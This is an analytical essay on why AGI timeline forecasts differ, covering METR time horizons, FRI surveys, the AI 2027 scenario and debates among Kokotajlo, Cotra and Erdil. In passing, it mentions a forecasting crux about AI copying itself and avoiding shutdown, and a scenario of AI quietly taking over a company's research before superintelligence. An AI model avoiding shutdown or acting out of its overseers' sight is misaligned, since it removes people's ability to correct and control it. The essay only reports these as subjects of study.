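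But other forecasts have also been too low. In a separate study of epidemic risk, most experts thought AI would not cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had done so by early 2025. In the spring 2026 survey, FRI's panel predicted what METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

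Those forecasts are now probably too low. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the same is true of the newest models, whose 50% horizons are about 40 hours, they can do tasks of about 4 hours with 80% reliability. This is a rough estimate, because METR has changed its tasks since the survey. The panel's median expert expected an 8-hour horizon at 80% reliability in 2030, and its superforecasters expected it in 2028.

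A single result can also show that a forecast was too late, decades before the forecast date. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents expected to wait 27 years for AI that could solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. One accepted proof by an AI now would show that this estimate was much too long. No comparable event could show so far in advance that a forecast of 2050 was too soon, so the forecasts that can already be graded are more likely to be ones that underestimated the pace of progress.

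### Forecasts of machine intelligence have often been too early

Older predictions of generally intelligent machines were mostly too early. Good's ultraintelligent machine, for example, did not arrive in the twentieth century. Participants in the 2022 tournament who expected slow progress pointed to failed predictions by Kurzweil and others. A 2012 study found that experts' long-range predictions about AI had been no more accurate than the public's, according to BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*.

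*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, shows how hard it is to grade such predictions. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs had been 2027, hence the title. By the time he and his coauthors wrote it, he considered 2027 an early but realistic possibility, but many news outlets presented it as a firm prediction. Ord expects critics to treat the whole argument as discredited if 2027 passes without the events in the scenario.

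Grading the scenario on its pace would be fairer. If events it places 12 months ahead take 18, the world is moving at two-thirds of the scenario's speed, which would still be fast. The authors' revisions to their forecasts are a rough guide. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic all moved their AGI dates later during 2025. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs to earlier dates.

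Other forecasters did much the same. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters over time. Only one of them moved their AGI forecast earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Tracking individuals avoids a problem with surveys, where the median can shift merely because different people answered.

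Sarma and colleagues find the shift toward earlier dates more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all show it. But these methods aren't really independent, because the forecasters all saw ChatGPT, and some teams in the 2022 tournament cited other people's forecasts among their reasons.

Even the arrival of AGI might do little to settle who forecast well, because good forecasters spread their probabilities widely. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top experts, but gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. He gives roughly 50% by about 2030, while Ord gives about 20% for transformative AI within five years. If we treat these as the same event, which is nearly right, its absence in the early 2030s would favor Ord by a factor of only 1.6 (0.8/0.5), and its arrival would favor Kokotajlo by 2.5 (0.5/0.2). Someone who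 strongly preferred either view beforehand could reasonably keep it.

### Why low benchmark forecasts don't settle the pace of social change

A forecast of social change depends on both when AI gains an ability and how long people then take to use it. So even if forecasters keep underestimating test scores, that alone is not a reason to move all their other dates earlier.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do a job in 2030 and to transform the industry ten years later, in 2040. If the ability arrives in 2027 and the ten-year lag is right, the industry changes in 2037. But if companies need 15 years, it changes in 2042, and the forecaster predicted the social change too early despite predicting the ability too late. The forecaster's record on benchmarks is evidence about when AI will gain the ability, but it is very little evidence about the lag.

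Forecasters may well err in the other direction about the lag and underestimate it, as McKinsey's respondents did when they expected job cuts too soon. Benchmarks also favor AI because their answers are easy to check, unlike decisions about how to run a hospital or whether to approve a building.

FRI's panel has made checkable forecasts of social change. By 2030, the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours and white-collar employment to have grown by 2% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The median expert also expects self-driving cars to provide 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, so their share would have to double every year for six years. Employment could easily beat its forecast while self-driving cars fall short, and an impressive AI score in math wouldn't help us judge which forecast was more likely to be met.

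The panel also treats AGI and social change as separate events. On a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, experts give AI an average 35% chance of reaching at least level 9 by 2040, but their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but many of these experts seem to think that before AI meets FRI's demanding definition of AGI, it could change society as much as agriculture did.

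To learn whether such forecasts are too slow, researchers need to record predictions about jobs, growth and adoption before the results are known. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) has started doing this by asking 560 people about AI's economic effects. About 400 were members of the public, and the rest were economists, AI specialists and forecasters with strong track records. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, so it is still too early to tell much about anyone's forecasting skill.

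## Why forecasters disagree

Different definitions explain some of the spread in published dates, but forecasters also disagree when they answer the same question. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. On at least three occasions since 2023, forecasters with opposing views have worked together to find out why. They rarely changed one another's minds, but they identified many of the assumptions on which they differ.

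### Opponents compare notes

In 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, hosted a written debate between three forecasters, published as *AI Timelines*. They were Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Each estimated how long it would take before AI could replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

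Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario that ends with superintelligent AI in the third quarter of 2026. He meant it as a thought experiment and not as his median forecast. Each of them gave their probability of AGI by 2027 if events followed the scenario up to a given step:

| Latest step in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4, which can also use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
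| Late 2024: a popular assistant that works on its own in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model that plays some unfamiliar games decently | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Converting these probabilities to odds shows how much the same events would change each person's view. Between the start and late 2025, Kokotajlo's odds rise 9-fold (from 1:1 to 9:1), Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's about 7-fold. They would react to the evidence in much the same way, so the large disagreement remaining in late 2025 would come mainly from their different starting odds.

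Erdil's estimate jumped from 30% to 95% at the last step because he took an ambiguous scenario to mean that AI was doing almost all the work of running the company. He said that if AI was doing only the research, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the spring of 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%.

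The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. A much better crux may not exist, because people who expected one answer to bring them much closer together would probably disagree less already.

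The third attempt, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), sets out what two teams with very different pictures of the future agree on. Some members of the teams spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. They all thought that AI would soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, that it might still fail to book a simple flight reliably in 2029, and that "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before then.

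Their longer-term forecasts differ sharply. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Forecasters can therefore disagree about the half-century after 2029 even if they agree about almost everything they will be able to check by then.

### Which event people mean

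In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind. Their definition also affects how long they think takeoff will last. Suppose that mild AGI arrives in 2028, strong AGI in 2033 and superintelligence in 2034. Takeoff to superintelligence then lasts six years if counted from mild AGI and one year if counted from strong AGI, even though the events are the same.

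In the 2023 debate, Cotra expected the first AI that could replace an OpenAI engineer to have something like instincts for coding, much as grizzly bears have instincts for catching salmon. It would be bad at learning unfamiliar skills but could still greatly speed up AI research. She therefore preferred to forecast transformative AI, a milder milestone than strong AGI, and thought strong AGI might come only later.

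The argument for a strict definition of AGI is that the abilities that looser definitions leave out may matter most. Kapoor and colleagues define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people. They broadly agree that AI will remain a "normal technology" until then, because people can move to other tasks when AI automates one. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, because it would be better than people at moving to new tasks too.

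Narayanan and Kapoor treat AGI as a property of an AI system together with its environment. They think no company can build strong AGI in a laboratory and then release it, because the system has to learn from real-world use. By this definition, some social change has to come before AGI, whereas someone who defines AGI by test results can expect it before society has changed much.

How much the skeptics and the worried experts in the 2023 collaboration seemed to disagree depended on the question. They gave almost the same probability, 90% and 88% respectively, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the skeptics' median estimate for when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045.

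Two people with the same forecast can seem to disagree when they emphasize different parts of it. In his Forethought essay, Ord observes that some people emphasize that AI could transform the world within a few years, while others emphasize that it will more likely take 10 to 20 years, and he believes both claims.

### Which trend, and from what date

A worked example shows how far apart two forecasters can be before they disagree about any evidence. Suppose both want to know when AI will be able to do a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Both start from Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, which METR published in May 2026. The number of doublings still needed is

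log₂(2,000 / 16) = 7.0

The first forecaster uses METR's doubling time since 2024, which is 89 days, and expects to wait 1.7 years. The second uses the doubling time since 2019, which is 197 days, and expects to wait 3.8 years. A third, who thinks a 50% success rate is too low to be useful, starts from the model's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which leaves 9.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours, at 50% reliability | From 3.1 hours, at 80% reliability |
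|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years (early 2028) | 2.3 years (mid-2028) |
| 4 months | 2.3 years (late 2028) | 3.1 years (mid-2029) |
| 197 days | 3.8 years (early 2030) | 5.0 years (mid-2031) |

All six forecasts use METR's measurements and assume steady exponential growth. The slowest still takes three times as long as the fastest.

Other reasonable choices widen the range. Forecasting when AI can do tasks of one working month instead of a working year requires 3.6 fewer doublings, which brings the date forward by 1.2 years at four months per doubling. Requiring 99% reliability pushes the date back. METR's formula, fitted to this model's 50% and 80% horizons, puts its 99% horizon at about 4 minutes. Getting from there to a working year takes nearly 15 doublings, or almost five years at the same pace. This estimate is too far outside the data to be a reliable measurement, but it shows why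 someone who needs dependable AI might expect a long wait.

Extending the recent trend makes sense if AI companies have permanently changed how they make progress. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, so a trend that starts in 2019 mostly reflects methods that companies have since improved on. But two years of data may show a one-time jump rather than a lasting change. METR's November 2026 figures, a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, are closer to the faster view. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year in mid-2028.

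Forecasters also disagree about how much extra time to allow for unexpected problems. Cotra and Erdil thought that Kokotajlo's timetable left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to plans that people imagine step by step, not to trends like Moore's law, whose slope nobody halves to allow for delays. He had already allowed for delays in the scenarios he could picture. He could easily see AGI arriving in 2025, two years away, so he doubled the wait and got 2027.

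Kokotajlo thought of such delays as adding about three years, while the others preferred to multiply the whole wait. With a multiplier of 2, a forecast of three years becomes six either way, but a forecast of 13 years becomes 16 by addition and 26 by multiplication. Forecasters who multiply therefore add far more time for delays if they already expect a long wait.

### Whether compute and spending keep growing

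A trend in time horizons will continue only if its causes continue. In 2023, AI companies were spending so little on training runs that they could increase their compute quickly by spending more. Participants in the debate called this a "compute overhang". Once companies had used it up, they would have to wait for new chip factories, data centers and power supplies, and progress would slow.

Kokotajlo thought AI would probably be able to replace remote workers before the overhang ran out, while Cotra put the chance at about 25%. This helps explain why their medians were nine years apart when their views were otherwise quite similar. If AI narrowly misses the necessary level during the years of rapid growth, the remaining progress takes much longer because the pace has slowed. A small disagreement about how much compute AGI needs can therefore lead to very different dates.

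Optimists can cite evidence that AI still has much room to grow. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4 was trained with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph. Revenue has also grown faster than the skeptics expected. In Erdil's median scenario of 2023, individual AI companies would earn about $30 billion a year after ten years. The Business Times reported in August 2026, less than three years later, that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion.

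Nobody can multiply spending indefinitely. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a $1 trillion computing cluster is probably close to the most the US economy could support. If AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030, its chance of arriving in any given year would then begin to fall. Current investment is also weaker evidence of imminent AGI than it seems. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts support each other. Some companies may be investing only because they fear a rival will build AGI first.

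If Whitfill and colleagues are right that time horizons grow in step with research compute, halving the growth rate of compute would double the wait in the worked example from 2.3 years to 4.6.

Erdil mainly doubted whether AI could be forecast from compute. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think a model like Davidson's had captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure of this, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. But if the approach was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he put a one-third chance on a wait of more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance on more than 175. His median of 40 years was therefore roughly a compromise between Cotra's forecast and a much longer one, and he had no particular reason to expect AGI in the 2060s.

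### Whether success on tests carries over to messy work

Both sides in the joint statement think that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system could outscore the best people on nearly all current benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard version of that test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. The two sides disagree about how much we can learn about jobs from such scores.

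Narayanan and Kapoor say the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people think they measure. An AI system could be superhuman at fixing the software bugs in a benchmark and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Much of a job depends on context that nobody has written down. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of asking AI to email a colleague to follow up on an earlier conversation. The AI can easily write the email, but it has no information about what was said.

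Kokotajlo and his coauthors accept that there is a gap but think it is smaller. They think some tests, such as the research engineering tasks in RE-Bench, are important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research. Kokotajlo has also argued that AI doesn't have to avoid mistakes as long as it notices them and recovers.

In the 2023 debate, much of this dispute was about transfer, the ability to apply learning to very different situations. Cotra's example was that human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies. GPT-4 had nothing like that ability, and Erdil had seen reports that it couldn't even play tic-tac-toe properly. He expected AI to keep such odd weaknesses for a long time. Cotra didn't expect much better transfer soon either, but she thought developers could manage without it by training AI directly on the work they wanted done.

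They did agree on a test. Erdil said he would move substantially toward the others' forecasts if an AI system trained on platform games, adventures and visual novels could play a first-person shooter decently after an hour of practice.

Cotra reviewed her predictions a little over a year later. In late 2023 she had begun to fund new tests of AI agents, with tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master them in two to three years, but it seemed on course to do so in about half that time. Everyday usefulness outside programming had grown more slowly than she expected. For example, she still didn't have an AI assistant that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it, though she had expected to have one by then. She moved her forecast earlier, but by less than she would have if progress had been faster than expected in both areas.

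### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

An AI that is good at programming but bad at almost everything else might still overcome its weaknesses quickly if it could do AI research. Kokotajlo relied on this argument in 2023. He thought if OpenAI had AI engineers who worked at ten times human speed, its methods would improve about ten times as fast. AI companies could also use such engineers long before other businesses did, because they wouldn't need to build a polished product first.

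Even on Kokotajlo's own figures, progress as a whole would speed up less than that. He thought that about half of AI progress came from more compute and half from better methods. If only the second half goes ten times as fast, progress overall goes 5.5 times as fast:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

Cotra agreed that a tenfold gain would come eventually, but did not expect it from the first AI that seemed able to do an engineer's job. Companies would first have to change how they worked, and the AI would have to improve. Erdil expected AI to help engineers more than it helped most other workers, but not to replace them, because it might lose track of a long argument, fail to fix slow and complicated code, or misjudge which ideas were promising.

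Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automating research would lead to superintelligence even if companies managed it. They think most of the obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, are outside the AI system, and better technical design can't remove them. The r model of a software explosion doesn't settle the disagreement, because its result depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

The evidence so far falls between the extremes. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which is far below Kokotajlo's tenfold gain in methods but hard to reconcile with the view that AI makes little difference to research.

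Forecasters can also count the same acceleration twice. If AI has already sped up research, the recent doubling time for horizons includes part of that effect. A forecaster who extends the 89-day trend and then moves the date even closer because AI will help with research has to assume that AI's help will keep growing. A forecaster who uses the 197-day trend does have to add the effect separately, because AI was of little use to researchers for most of the period that trend covers.

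### How long society takes to adopt it

Some people expect AGI very soon but expect ordinary life to change slowly. Cotra suspects that this combination is now common among people who aren't very worried about AI. To make the disagreement concrete, she asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. How many years of progress, at the pace of the past 20 years, would these fields make in each calendar year?

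Forecasters who predict a fast takeoff expect little progress at first, while AI improves itself for some months, and then centuries' worth within months or even days. In what Cotra calls the slow view, AI also has to automate physical work such as making chips, so the acceleration takes several years, but the world still becomes unrecognizable. Many skeptics expect research to go only modestly faster, and some of them think AI will only keep progress from slowing down.

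A forecaster's predicted date for AGI can be a poor guide to how much change they expect over the next decade. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 but slow adoption may predict less change by 2036 than someone who expects AGI in 2033 and a fast takeoff.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow adoption on how earlier general-purpose technologies spread. Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of a highly productive person would take a few years, perhaps as long as a decade, to transform the economy, because people wouldn't start using them immediately. Intelligence may also not be the main limit on discovery. Several scientists often have the same idea at about the same time, which suggests that ideas depend on surrounding conditions as well as on brilliant people.

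The best argument that AI could spread faster than past technologies is that people had to adapt to those technologies, while strong AGI could do much of the adapting itself. If an AI system can learn a company's procedures as quickly as a good new employee, the company doesn't have to redesign its work before using it. AI might also have large effects with only a few early adopters. Cotra notes that if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country that had it could probably impose its will on everyone else, even if few businesses had adopted AI.

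The case for slow adoption is strong for AI that still makes unpredictable mistakes, and *AI 2027* accepts it for AI well short of strong AGI. The case is weaker for AI that can do everything the best people can, because no earlier technology is comparable.

### Priors, incentives and who answers

Forecasters also start with different assumptions about what is normal. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried experts started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The skeptics had some reason to be wary of such arguments, since one with five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, has only a 33% chance of being right at every step.

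One reader of the project's results replied that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory because they have no past cases. Their long arguments may come from what they are predicting rather than from how they usually think. It would help to know whether they also trust such arguments on other subjects, but the project didn't test this.

Social influence matters as well. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers can be sensible, since they may know something the forecaster doesn't, but it can also keep a whole group wrong.

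AI companies benefit from short forecasts when they raise money. Cotra noticed that some of their employees predicted that AGI would arrive between 2020 and 2025, as one might expect from their incentives and social circle. Another reader made a similar point about people who work on AI safety, whose work matters most if the danger is near.

The choice of participants also limits what the comparisons can show. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 collaboration, and its staff and the wider effective altruism community suggested the worried experts. The gap between 2045 and 2450 is real for those 22 people, but AI experts and professional forecasters in general might have answered differently.

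### What new data could settle

| Dispute | Could data settle it? | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AGI | No | Forecasters have to agree on wording or name a specific ability |
| How fast time horizons grow | Mostly, within a year or two | From 40 hours, a year of growth leads to about 690 hours at 89 days per doubling and 145 at 197 days |
| Whether compute keeps growing | Yes, by about 2030 | The size of new training runs and data centers |
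| Whether test results carry over to messy work | Largely | Reliable flight bookings, or quick learning of an unfamiliar kind of game |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Partly | Company records that outsiders can check |
| How fast society adopts AI | Yes, but slowly | Earnings, finished products and the pace of physical technology |

To distinguish 690 hours from 145, METR would need tasks that long and would have to pay people to spend weeks or months on each one. The dispute may therefore stay open because nobody collects the data that could settle it.

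New evidence has brought some opponents closer together. At the time of the debate, Erdil's median for the automation of remote work was about 2063. He moved it to about 2055 after AI benchmark scores and revenue rose faster than he had expected, and by March 2026, according to Forethought, it was 2045. Kokotajlo has moved his forecast for a similar milestone slightly later, to 2030. The gap between their forecasts has shrunk from 36 years to about 15.

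The two sides that wrote the joint statement are working on measures that could show early which of their two futures is coming. They already agree that one important sign would be AI beginning to improve itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. But that sign could come very late. In Kokotajlo's 2023 scenario, AI takes over one company's research only about six months before superintelligence arrives, and the public learns of it through leaks.
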